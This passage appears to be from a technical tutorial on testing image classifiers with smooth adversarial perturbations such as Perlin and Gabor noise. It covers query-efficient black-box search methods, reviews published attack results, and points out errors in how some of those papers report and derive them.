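Noise functions, by contrast, have very few parameters. Computer graphics uses them to generate textures such as cloud and wood grain. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) tried two of them as universal perturbations, each controlled by four parameters.

Perlin noise starts from a grid of points laid over the picture, with a random direction at each point. Each direction defines a slope, and the noise p(x, y) blends the slopes from the four surrounding grid points using the curve 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³. The function then adds several copies, called octaves, each with a grid twice as fine as the last:

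$$S(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{\Omega}p\Big(\frac{2^{k-1}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{k-1}y}{\lambda_y}\Big).$$

Up to this point the pattern is fairly smooth. Co and colleagues then passed it through a sine:

$$G(x,y)=\sin\!\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big).$$

The four parameters are the grid spacings $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$, the number of octaves Ω and the sine frequency φ. At φ = 30, a change of 1/60 in S takes the sine from its highest value to its lowest, so gradual variations in S become tightly packed bands along its contours.

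Gabor noise scatters copies of a small wave patch over the picture:

$$g(x,y)=e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\!\Big[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega)\Big].$$

Here λ is the wavelength, ω is the direction of the wave, σ controls the size of the patch (in this formula, a larger σ makes the patch smaller), and ξ is the number of directions the noise combines. Co and colleagues also evened out the contrast, so that the pattern varies between its extremes everywhere. Gabor noise has little in common with an attack based on a Gabor frame, which leaves every pixel value free.

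In both cases the output is a nonlinear function of the parameters, so these families don't have the form δ = Bc. They also depend on a random seed, which fixes the directions on the Perlin grid and the positions of the Gabor patches. A tester should record the seed, because the four numbers alone don't determine the pattern.

These patterns show most clearly that a small search dimension doesn't imply smoothness. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) produces sharper edges than the sine does by keeping only the sign of the Perlin noise, so every pixel changes by exactly +ε or −ε. If such a pattern consists of regular stripes 20 pixels wide, about a fifth of its squared length lies in waves too short for the r = 1/8 cosine block. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) adds eight octaves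 of Perlin noise without a sine and describes the noise as smooth. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "Perlin noise" alone whether a test used smooth perturbations.

Hard-edged stripes also have an advantage under an ℓ∞ budget because they change every pixel by the full amount allowed. Sine-shaped stripes of the same amplitude have only 71% of their ℓ2 size.

### How often one noise pattern causes errors

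Co and colleagues applied 1,000 Perlin patterns and 1,000 Gabor patterns, with randomly chosen parameters, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The ℓ∞ budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale. As a baseline, they used 10,000 random noise patterns that changed every pixel value by +16 or −16. These have the largest ℓ2 norm the budget allows, so the Perlin and Gabor patterns had no advantage in size.

They measured the universal evasion rate, the percentage of all photographs that the model mislabels under one fixed pattern. Unlike the attack success rate, it includes photographs that the model already got wrong. On Inception v3, which mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs, the rates were:

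| | Random noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median pattern | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Strongest pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The random patterns were all nearly equally damaging, while the procedural patterns varied a great deal. A typical procedural pattern was far more damaging than the most damaging random one.

The Perlin pattern that was strongest against Inception v3 also worked on the other networks. The table below gives the error rate it caused and, for each type of pattern, the percentage of photographs that the model mislabeled with at least one pattern of that type.

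| Model | No perturbation | One Perlin pattern | Any of 10,000 random | Any of 1,000 Gabor | Any of 1,000 Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| Same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% |

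After removing the original errors, the attack success rate for the single Perlin pattern is at least 81% on VGG-19, 66% on Inception v3 and 32% on the adversarially trained network. Random noise did worst in the last three columns, even though it had ten times as many attempts. With only four parameters, a tester can also use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query based on past ones, instead of picking parameters at random.

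Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, repeated the Gabor test on three of these architectures with a budget of 12. They counted changed labels instead of wrong ones, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. The median Gabor pattern changed the label of 55.5% of photographs on VGG-19, 46.8% on ResNet-50 and 34.9% on Inception v3. Random noise changed the label of 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2%, respectively. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a ranking based on one kind of perturbation may not hold for another.

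Photographs also differ widely in how often their labels change, which an average rate does not show. On Inception v3, a quarter of the photographs changed label under at most 0.3% of the Gabor patterns, and another quarter under at least 65.6%. In the 2018 experiments, Gabor and Perlin noise affected largely the same photographs on any given model, with correlations of about 0.9. A tester should report results per photograph as well as per pattern, since an average rate of 50% may mean that half of the photographs nearly always fail.

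Some of the errors have an obvious visual explanation. The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 produced the label "window screen" for 37.8% of the misclassified photographs, and Perlin noise often produced "brain coral". Most patterns had no dominant wrong label, however. For about 80% of Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label applied to no more than 10% of the photographs.

These networks all date from 2014 to 2017, so the rates show how those models behaved and shouldn't be used to predict a current model's error rate.

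### The effect of pattern frequency

Co and colleagues use "frequency" to mean how closely spaced edges are, which differs from the frequency of a cosine wave. Wide stripes with hard edges have a low edge frequency but still contain short cosine waves at their edges.

With Gabor noise, wider bands caused more errors on every model. The correlation between λ and the evasion rate was at least 0.52, and it reached 0.90 on the adversarially trained network. With Perlin noise, thinner bands caused more errors on the four ordinarily trained networks, while wider bands caused more errors on the adversarially trained one.

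These results needn't conflict, because a correlation measures only a linear trend and the two functions cover different ranges of band width. If medium-width bands work best, widening the bands could help with one function and narrowing them could help with the other. Co and colleagues suggest that adversarial training mostly exposed the fifth network to high-frequency perturbations, which would explain why wide bands still worked on it. Testing the whole range of widths is safer than reusing a setting that worked on a differently trained model.

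### Simplex and Worley noise

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) added two more functions, simplex noise and Worley noise. Simplex noise resembles Perlin noise but uses a grid of triangles instead of squares, which removes visible horizontal and vertical streaks. Worley noise scatters points over the picture and sets each pixel according to its distance from the nearest one, which produces a pattern of cells.

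At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0465, or about 12/255, these were the universal evasion rates on ImageNet:

| Model | Simplex noise (four-dimensional version) | Worley noise (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Network found by automated search | 36.2% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, and Simplex noise did slightly better on all four networks. The printed Simplex rates for two of the networks are identical to four digits, so one of them needs checking. Yan and colleagues conclude that both functions outperform Perlin noise, but they tested Perlin noise with only one grid spacing and sine frequency. Perlin patterns varied so much on Inception v3 that a single setting is not enough to establish a ranking.

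With Worley noise, the number of parameters can depend on how the tester runs the search. If the seed is random, the only parameter is the number of points. A tester who instead moves 100 points individually is searching over 200 coordinates, although the patterns look the same.

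## Searching for the coefficients that make a model fail

The best way to search depends on the number of coefficients, m, and on what the model returns. A tester can search six brightness coefficients almost exhaustively, but 2,352 cosine coefficients need a method that uses the results of earlier queries. The limits in this table are rough.

| Model returns | Coefficients | Search |
|---|---|---|
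| Scores or labels | Up to about 6 | Grid or random draws |
| Scores | Up to a few dozen | Bayesian optimisation |
| Scores | Hundreds or thousands | Coordinate search or evolution strategy |
| Labels only | Hundreds or thousands | Walk along the decision boundary |
| Gradients | Any number | Gradient steps from several starting points |

### Grids and random draws

A grid with five values per coefficient needs 25 queries for two coefficients and 15,625 for six, so it becomes impractical as coefficients are added. Random sampling works with any number of queries, and it also gives an estimate of how common failures are.

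1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient.
2. Query the extreme combinations. Six coefficients have 64 of them, and if the loss were linear in the coefficients, the worst setting would be one of these.
3. Draw further settings at random between the limits.
4. Record the score for every query, including the ones the model gets right.
5. Draw again in a smaller range around the worst few settings.

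If a fraction p of the allowed settings causes an error, the probability that n random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 5% for p = 1% and n = 300. So 300 draws without an error are fair evidence that failures occupy less than about 1% of the range, though a small region of failures could still exist.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the queries so far and uses it to choose the next one. It needs a number that shows how close the model is to an error. With F_k for the probability that the model gives class k, and y for the correct class, a common choice is

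$$h(c)=\max_{k\neq y}\log F_k(x+\delta)-\log F_y(x+\delta),$$

which is positive exactly when the model mislabels the picture. The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c) for every setting c. If h* is the highest value found so far, the expected improvement at c is

$$EI(c)=\sigma(c)\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\phi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\mu(c)-h^*}{\sigma(c)},$$

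where Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. It is large where the prediction is high or very uncertain.

1. Rescale every coefficient to run from 0 to 1.
2. Query five or more settings spread over the range.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results.
4. Find the setting with the largest expected improvement. This needs no queries.
5. Query it. Stop if the model makes an error, and otherwise return to step 3.

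Co and colleagues used this method to choose the four parameters of Perlin noise separately for each photograph. An attack succeeded if Inception v3 gave any wrong label to a photograph it had previously classified correctly. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), and the attacker could see the model's output scores.

| Search | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries per success |
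|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin noise, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 |
| Perlin noise, random parameters | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates gradients from small changes in the parameters, and the bandit attack estimates a gradient over a far larger space. Ten times as many queries raised the success rate of Bayesian optimisation by only 1.2 points, so for most of the remaining photographs, probably no perturbation in this family makes the model fail. The bandit attack was much slower but eventually overtook Bayesian optimisation.

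The figure of 7.0 is due less to the optimiser than it appears, because even a typical random Perlin pattern makes this network mislabel more than half of all photographs. For many photographs, the first or second random draw is enough. The optimiser mainly helps with the harder ones, which raise the average for random draws to 36.3.

The method can also find a universal perturbation by testing each pattern on a whole set of pictures. Using 50 training photographs, Co and colleagues found a Perlin pattern that caused errors on 71.4% of 5,000 others. Bayesian optimisation converged within 100 evaluations, or about 5,000 queries. But about one random pattern in fifty caused errors on at least 70.2%, so a tester could have done nearly as well by trying a few dozen random patterns and keeping the best.

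Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, extended the method well beyond a few dozen coefficients by searching over small grids of 48 to 972 values and enlarging each value into a square tile. They attacked ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, access to the model's scores and at most 200 queries, and 74.2% of attacks produced a wrong label. Successful attacks took 17 queries on average, with a median of 6. The best competing method, a combinatorial search, succeeded in 72.3% of attacks, with an average of 79 queries.

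A median of 6 queries is suspiciously low. The search starts with five random patterns, and the printed algorithm cannot stop before its sixth query, so at least half of the successful runs ended at the first pattern the optimiser chose. The optimiser can't have learned much about hundreds of coefficients from five results. The attack also draws its starting values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and clips them at ±0.05. About 96% of such values lie beyond that limit, so nearly every tile starts at full strength. A random mosaic of full-strength tiles may be enough to make the model fail on many of these photographs, and a run with random mosaics alone would have shown whether it is.

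With more than 1,000 queries, both the combinatorial search and the bandit attack did better than Bayesian optimisation. On MNIST, nine coefficients were too few, and searching all 784 pixels worked less well than searching a smaller grid.

### Coordinate search

When there are hundreds or thousands of coefficients, changing one at a time is often enough to make a model fail. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) call their version of this method SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It needs the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

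1. Put the patterns of an orthonormal basis in random order.
2. Add the next pattern, multiplied by a step size ε, and query.
3. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change.
4. If it doesn't, subtract the pattern instead and query again. Keep that change if it helps, and otherwise skip the pattern.
5. Continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

Because the patterns are orthonormal, the ℓ2 size after T patterns is at most ε√T. With ε = 0.2, 400 patterns give a size of at most 4. Halving ε allows four times as many patterns for the same size.

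In the pixel basis each pattern is one pixel value, and in the cosine basis it is one wave. The cosine version started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added more if it used them all up. Guo, Gardner and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50:

| | Pixels | Cosine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Any wrong label: average queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
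| Any wrong label: average ℓ2 size | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Chosen wrong label: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Chosen wrong label: average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Chosen wrong label: success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

A search succeeds whenever the label changes, and the size of the perturbation is limited only by a cap on the number of steps. Among sampled directions, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct label for 98% of cosine waves but only 73% of single pixels. The pixel search therefore wastes more of its queries.

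When the search had to make the model output a chosen label, the cosine version had a lower median number of queries than the pixel version but a higher average, because it was faster on most photographs and very slow on a few. It still failed on about 2.5% of photographs (3.5% according to the paper's table) after 60,000 queries. The pixel search succeeded on all of them, so a tester who ran only the cosine search could mistake those photographs for robust ones.

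### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy needs more queries per step than coordinate search, but each step changes all the coefficients. The relighting attack on CLIP models also used an evolution strategy.

1. Draw n random coefficient vectors z₁, …, zₙ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Query the current coefficients c with each σzᵢ added and subtracted, where σ is a small constant.
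3. Estimate the gradient of the loss as

$$\hat g_c=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(c+\sigma z_i)-L(c-\sigma z_i)\big]z_i.$$

4. Move c a short distance along the estimate.
5. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, scale it down, then repeat.

Using opposite pairs cancels the part of the loss that is the same for every draw, which would otherwise add a lot of noise.

Guo and colleagues restricted an existing attack of this kind, natural evolution strategies, to low-frequency waves. The attack had access to ResNet-50's loss and aimed to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The restriction reduced the median number of queries in successful runs from 22,389 to 12,444. It also raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6% of photographs, so the lower median probably includes some hard cases that the other leaves out.

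A ratio of r = 1/2 keeps a large block of 37,632 coefficients, a quarter of the original number. If that block held the whole gradient, then by the earlier formula for gradient estimates, the same accuracy could take as little as a quarter of the queries. The measured reduction in queries was a little under half.

### Searching when the model returns only a label

If the model returns only labels, most pictures near the original get the same label, so the tester can't tell whether a change helped. The boundary attack avoids this problem by starting from a picture that the model already mislabels and moving it closer to the original.

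1. Start from random noise or, for a chosen label, from a photograph with that label.
2. Move towards the original picture in a straight line, using binary search to stop just before the label becomes correct.
3. Add a random perturbation from the chosen family, then rescale so that the distance from the original stays the same.
4. Move a small fraction of the way towards the original.
5. Query. Keep the new picture if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back and draw again.
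6. Take larger steps inwards when most attempts succeed and smaller ones when most fail.

Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave any wrong label and the mean squared error between the original and perturbed images was below 0.001, which corresponds to an ℓ2 perturbation size of about 12.3. Using low-frequency perturbations reduced the median number of queries needed on ResNet-50 from 4,020 to 1,128.

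Half of that gain is unrelated to frequency. The original attack makes two queries per round, one after the sideways step and one after the step inwards. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the sideways step, so their version needs only one. The original attack's 4,020 queries therefore amount to about 2,010 rounds, and the number of rounds fell by a factor of about 1.8, similar to the saving for the evolution strategy.

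The starting picture differs from the original at every frequency, and later steps shrink that difference without removing it. The final perturbation therefore combines a low-frequency wave with leftover noise or traces of a photograph, so it isn't fully smooth. To stay within the smooth family, the tester has to start from a perturbation in that family that already causes an error, using a large budget to find one.

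*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) used Perlin noise for the sideways steps instead. The attacks tried to make Inception v3 output a chosen label, and counted as successful if the ℓ2 size of the perturbation fell below 25.89 within 15,000 queries. Perlin noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. The paper also tested a mask that concentrates changes where the current picture and the original differ most. The mask alone gave a success rate of 44%, and combining it with Perlin noise gave 80%. Adding gradients from another network raised the rate to 85%, with a median of 5,432 queries.

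QEBA, the label-only attack of Li and colleagues, estimates a gradient at the boundary instead of walking at random:

1. Add 100 small random perturbations from the subspace to a picture on the boundary, one at a time, and query each result.
2. Give a perturbation the sign +1 if the picture has the chosen wrong label and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Multiply each perturbation by its sign and average them to estimate the gradient.
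4. Move along the estimate, then return to the boundary by binary search towards the original picture.

Li and colleagues compared three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions with the full space on 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. One consisted of small grids enlarged by smooth interpolation, another of low-frequency cosine waves, and the last of principal components of gradients from other networks. These are the percentages of pairs that reached a mean squared error of 0.001:

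| Queries | All pixels | Interpolated grid | Cosine waves | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Each pair accounts for two percentage points, so we can't tell from these data which of the three subspaces works best. All three clearly do better than the full space, but the gap narrows as the number of queries grows.

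Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, returned to Bayesian optimisation and needed far fewer queries because they set a fixed, large perturbation budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 20 and at most 1,000 queries, they made ResNet-50 mislabel 66.7% of photographs, using 55 queries on average. They searched over low-frequency Fourier waves. Replacing these with the same number of random vectors halved the success rate to 33.3%.

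Their best comparison is with Sign-OPT, a label-only method that estimates the direction of the nearest boundary. It succeeded on 43.5% of photographs when it searched over all pixels and on 56.0% when they restricted it to Fourier waves. So the restriction to waves accounts for about half of the gap between 43.5% and 66.7%.

The cause of the other half is less clear. Until the first error, every query returns the same value, "still correct", so the Gaussian process can only steer the search away from settings close to earlier ones. Random draws in hundreds of dimensions are rarely close together anyway, so drawing Fourier coefficients at random and scaling them to the full budget might work about as well. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues didn't test this.

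### Searching with gradients

White-box testers can avoid most of these difficulties by searching with the coefficient gradient Bᵀg, or with a gradient computed by the chain rule for families such as rotation and blur.

1. Choose zero and several random settings within the budget as starting points.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients and divide it by its length.
3. Move the coefficients along it, starting with steps of about a tenth of the budget and halving them when the loss stops rising.
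4. Scale all the coefficients down together if the perturbation exceeds the budget.
5. Keep the worst setting seen at any point, which may not be the last one.
6. Save that picture in its final file format and query it again.

A tester interested in black-box attacks should still start with a pilot on a model whose gradients are known, running both a gradient search and a black-box search. If the gradient search finds failures on 80% of the pilot images and the black-box search finds them on 50%, the black-box search has missed failures on at least 30% of the images.

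### What the query counts have in common

The published counts range from 7 to more than 20,000, mostly because the tasks differ. This table converts each size limit to the largest mean squared error it allows when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Search | Model returns | Required label | Largest error allowed | Comparison search | Restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin parameters, Co and colleagues | Scores | Any wrong | 0.0039 | 224 average | 8.4 average |
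| Tiles, Shukla and colleagues (2019) | Scores | Any wrong | 0.0025 | 79 average | 17 average |
| Fourier waves, Shukla and colleagues (2021) | Labels | Any wrong | 0.0027 | 858 average | 55 average |
| SimBA, Guo and colleagues (2019) | Scores | Any wrong | None set | 944 median | 582 median |
| Boundary attack, Guo and colleagues (2018) | Labels | Any wrong | 0.001 | 4,020 median | 1,128 median |
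| Evolution strategy, Guo and colleagues (2018) | Loss | Chosen | 0.0009 | 22,389 median | 12,444 median |
| Perlin steps, Brunner and colleagues | Labels | Chosen | 0.0025 | Over 15,000 median | 10,826 median |

The lowest query counts come from searches that accept any wrong label and allow large perturbations. SimBA had no size limit, but its cosine perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 3.06, equivalent to an error of about 0.00006. This is about one-sixtieth of the maximum for the Perlin patterns, so comparing SimBA's 582 queries with the Perlin search's 8.4 tells us little about which search is better.

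Brunner and colleagues' medians cover all photographs, including those where the attack failed, while the averages in the top three rows cover only successes. Leaving out failures improves the average of a search that stops early on difficult pictures. The most useful results to report are success rates at several query limits, with the same budget for every search.

When the methods compared were otherwise fairly similar, restricting the search to smooth patterns cut the number of queries by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The larger reductions were also due to a different optimiser or to rounds that used fewer queries. All the networks in the table date from before 2018, so the ratios are probably a better guide to current models than the query counts.

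### Why the loss is smoother along cosine waves

A search can use even fewer queries if it can predict the loss between the points it has tried. Tran, Lu and Zhang, in *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses*, found that such prediction works when the image is perturbed along cosine waves but not when it is perturbed along single pixels.

Their explanation starts from the kinks in a network. A common type of unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through, so its slope changes abruptly at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring outputs, adds another kink wherever a different output becomes the largest. Take a one-dimensional signal with N values and a filter with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the tester changes a single value, the slope after pooling can jump by as much as |w₁| + |w₂|. A cosine wave of length 1 spreads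 the change over the whole signal, so each value moves by at most √(2/N), and the jump is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2N}\,\big(|w_1|+|w_2|+|w_3|\big).$$

(Tran and colleagues print a smaller bound for low frequencies. It holds when pooling switches between two active neighbours, but not when a unit switches off.)

The wave passes through many more units than a single pixel does, so it produces more kinks. But the kinks are small and occur at different points, and together they look like a gentle curve. The derivation covers only one filter and one pooling step, so it makes smoothness plausible for a full network but does not prove it.

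Tran, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness*, sampled the loss of four networks along 100 short lines around each of 50 images, and fitted a parabola to the values on each line. The parabolas predicted the loss closely along cosine waves, with an average error about ten times smaller than along pixels.

The parabola is most useful when SimBA would give up on a wave. Let p₀ be the current probability of the correct label, and p₊ and p₋ the probabilities after adding and subtracting ε times the wave. If both are higher than p₀, SimBA makes no change and has wasted two queries. A parabola through the three points has its minimum at

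$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{p_--p_+}{p_+-2p_0+p_-},$$

where the predicted probability is

$$p_0-\frac{(p_+-p_-)^2}{8\,(p_+-2p_0+p_-)}.$$

Suppose p₀ = 0.48, p₊ = 0.54 and p₋ = 0.50. The parabola's minimum is at −0.25ε, where the predicted value is 0.4775. The search takes this small step without another query. Both papers print these formulas with the opposite signs. A tester who copied them would step to +0.25ε, where the same parabola gives 0.4875, and so would make the model more confident in the correct label.

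The gain from any one wave is small, but a search can take hundreds of these steps. The 2021 version also adjusts the step size when a query does lower the probability. For chosen labels on ImageNet, it compared with other searches as follows:

| | Inception v3: average queries | Inception v3: success | ResNet-50: average queries | ResNet-50: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, cosine waves | 16,419 | 90.0% | 8,761 | 95.5% |
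| Square Attack | 15,211 | 95.0% | 7,506 | 99.5% |
| With interpolation | 12,856 | 97.5% | 6,115 | 100% |

Square Attack changes random square patches of an image. The perturbations had similar average ℓ2 sizes on ResNet-50, between 8.8 and 9.1, which makes the comparison fairer than most. On small CIFAR-10 images the advantage was less consistent, and Square Attack needed fewer queries on one of the two networks.

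The later version takes larger steps and keeps the perturbation at the full ℓ2 budget. Tran and colleagues tried it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 50 photographs and a budget of 12. It removed the top three labels from 82% of the photographs, and the successful attempts took 205 queries on average.

Interpolation depends on accurate scores. A service that rounds probabilities to whole percentages may return the same value three times, and the formula then divides zero by zero. The tester should skip interpolation when the denominator is no larger than the rounding error.

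### When to learn a subspace

Cosine waves are the same for every model and need no preparation. A learned subspace uses gradients from models the tester can inspect, in the hope that the model under test has similar gradients.

Li and colleagues' principal components required substantial computation and storage. They computed gradients for 280,000 ImageNet images, averaged over five networks, and extracted 9,408 components. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the gradients alone take up about 170 gigabytes. The components worked no better than the cosine waves or the interpolated grid. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions.

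In Liu, Shi and colleagues' experiments, only the nonlinear autoencoder clearly beat an unrestricted search. It compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them, so it can represent a curved set of perturbations that no linear subspace of the same dimension could contain. That makes it the more promising kind of learned perturbation family, although its output may not be smooth and the shortcuts that rely on an orthonormal basis no longer apply.

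On MNIST, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues compared simple tiles with a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate images from a few random numbers. The two performed about equally well, even though the tiles needed no training data.

A tester can also use another model's gradient. Brunner and colleagues mixed such gradients into their random steps. On ImageNet, using a network whose perturbations transferred poorly raised the success rate only from 33% to 38%. In a competition against defended models, adding gradients from two networks, one of them adversarially trained, reduced the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation after 1,000 queries from 15.1 with Perlin noise alone to 9.5. The choice of networks may explain much of the difference between these results, though the images and the models under attack also changed.

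A learned family is therefore worth trying when the tester has substitute models similar to the one under test, a large set of suitable images and enough planned attacks to justify the training. If the family is a linear subspace, the tester can check it with little computation before any attack by taking gradients from a network and images left out of the training, then comparing the learned subspace's share of the gradient energy with that of a cosine block with the same m. If the learned share isn't clearly higher, the cosine block is the better choice.

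### How a search goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to report a stalled search as evidence of robustness. L-BFGS on Perlin parameters left 13.5% of photographs correctly labelled after 1,000 queries, while Bayesian optimisation on the same family of perturbations left 7.2%, so the 6.3-point difference came from failures of the search. To estimate this error, a tester can run a much longer search on some pilot images and count how many of the misclassifications it finds are also found by the normal search.

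Too few restarts cause the same problem. If one run finds an existing failure 40% of the time, five independent runs will all miss it about 8% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 0.6% of the time. Restarts should begin far apart, because small changes to one starting point may lead back to the same poor solution. The boundary attack can also stall when its steps become too small. Brunner and colleagues restored the original step size after every success and after 50 failures in a row. They often needed the reset after 50 failures with ordinary noise, but seldom with Perlin noise.

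Bad scaling can make the search almost insensitive to a coefficient. The Perlin parameters include a grid spacing of up to 299 pixels and a number of octaves between 1 and 4. A step of 1 hardly changes the spacing but covers a third of the octave range. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 helps, and a logarithmic scale is better for spacings, since going from 5 to 10 pixels matters more than going from 205 to 210. A Gaussian process can learn a separate scale for each coefficient, but five starting points are too few for this.

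Guo and colleagues' evolution strategy clipped every pixel change beyond 0.03, so the failures it found may owe something to hard edges as well as to smooth waves. A tester can avoid clipping by choosing a family that preserves the norm of the budget. Tiles preserve the ℓ∞ norm and orthonormal waves preserve the ℓ2 norm, and in Shukla, Sahu and colleagues' tests each family did better under its own norm:

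| Family | Success, ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 | Success, ℓ2 budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Fourier waves | 59.2% | 66.7% |

If the tester fills only the low-frequency corner of the grid of Fourier coefficients, the inverse transform gives complex numbers. Keeping only the real part divides the perturbation's ℓ2 norm by about √2, so an intended norm of 20 becomes about 14. The tester can catch this by measuring the finished perturbation.

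Rounding to 8 bits can spoil the search as well as its final result. If the values in a 224 × 224 colour picture typically change by half a rounding step, the total change has an ℓ2 size of about 0.76. When probes are much smaller than that, most pixels round to the same values every time and the queries provide almost no information. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with commercial face-recognition services. They rounded each probe before sending it and used the rounded change, rather than the intended one, to estimate the gradient.

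## Comparing smooth perturbations with pixel-wise noise on equal terms

Suppose both searches ran properly, and cosine waves made a model fail on 60% of photographs and pixel-wise noise on 50%. The tester still can't conclude that the model is weaker against cosine waves, because the order might reverse under another norm. In the 2021 label-only tests by Shukla and colleagues, tiles were more effective than Fourier waves under ℓ∞ but less effective under ℓ2, with the same network and number of coefficients.

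### How the choice of norm favours one kind of perturbation

An ℓ∞ budget limits a perturbation's highest peak, and an ℓ2 budget limits its length. Sign noise moves every value by the full amount, so it has the greatest length that a given peak allows. With a budget of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour picture, that length is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx12.2.$$

A linear ramp from −8/255 at the left of the image to 8/255 at the right reaches the limit only at those two edges. Its mean square is a third of its squared peak, so its length is 12.2/√3, or about 7.0. The table gives the same calculation for other patterns, and the peak each one reaches if the tester fixes the length at 7.0 instead.

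| Pattern | ℓ2 length with a peak of 8/255 | Peak with an ℓ2 length of 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign noise, or stripes with hard edges | 12.2 | 4.6/255 |
| Stripes with a cosine profile | 8.6 | 6.5/255 |
| Linear ramp | 7.0 | 8/255 |
| One cosine coefficient, varying both across and down | 6.1 | 9.2/255 |
| Random draw from the r = 1/8 cosine block | 2.4 to 3 | 18/255 to 23/255 |

The last row is an estimate. A random mixture of many waves has a few peaks four or five times as high as its typical value. Because the ℓ∞ budget limits the highest peak, most pixels change by much less than the budget allows.

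The linear approximation shows how much this matters for a search with gradients. For a block with an energy share of 0.40, restricting the search to that block makes the largest possible rise in the loss under ℓ2 about 1.6 times smaller. Under ℓ∞, pixel-wise noise raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, which at 8/255 is about 9.7‖g‖₂ if the gradient's values follow a bell curve. A tester who projects the gradient onto the block and scales it down until the highest peak fits gets a field of length 2.4 to 3, which raises the loss by only 1.5 to 1.9 times ‖g‖₂, five or six times less than pixel-wise noise. A better search flattens the peaks and can approach 6.1‖g‖₂, about 1.6 times less than pixel-wise noise. A poor result for smooth fields under ℓ∞ may therefore be due more to the scaling than to the model.

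Sets of allowed perturbations can have the same volume even if one contains much larger perturbations than the other, so matching their volumes, as Kouni and colleagues did for their Gabor attack, does not replace using a norm. For example, in 150,528 dimensions, stretching a ball a thousandfold in one direction and shrinking it by about 0.005% in all the others leaves its volume unchanged.

### Equal size and visibility

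Randomly shuffling the pixels of the linear ramp turns its gentle shading into grain but leaves every ℓp norm unchanged, because these norms depend only on the pixels' values, not their positions. An ℓp norm therefore can't measure smoothness, and it is a poor measure of what people notice.

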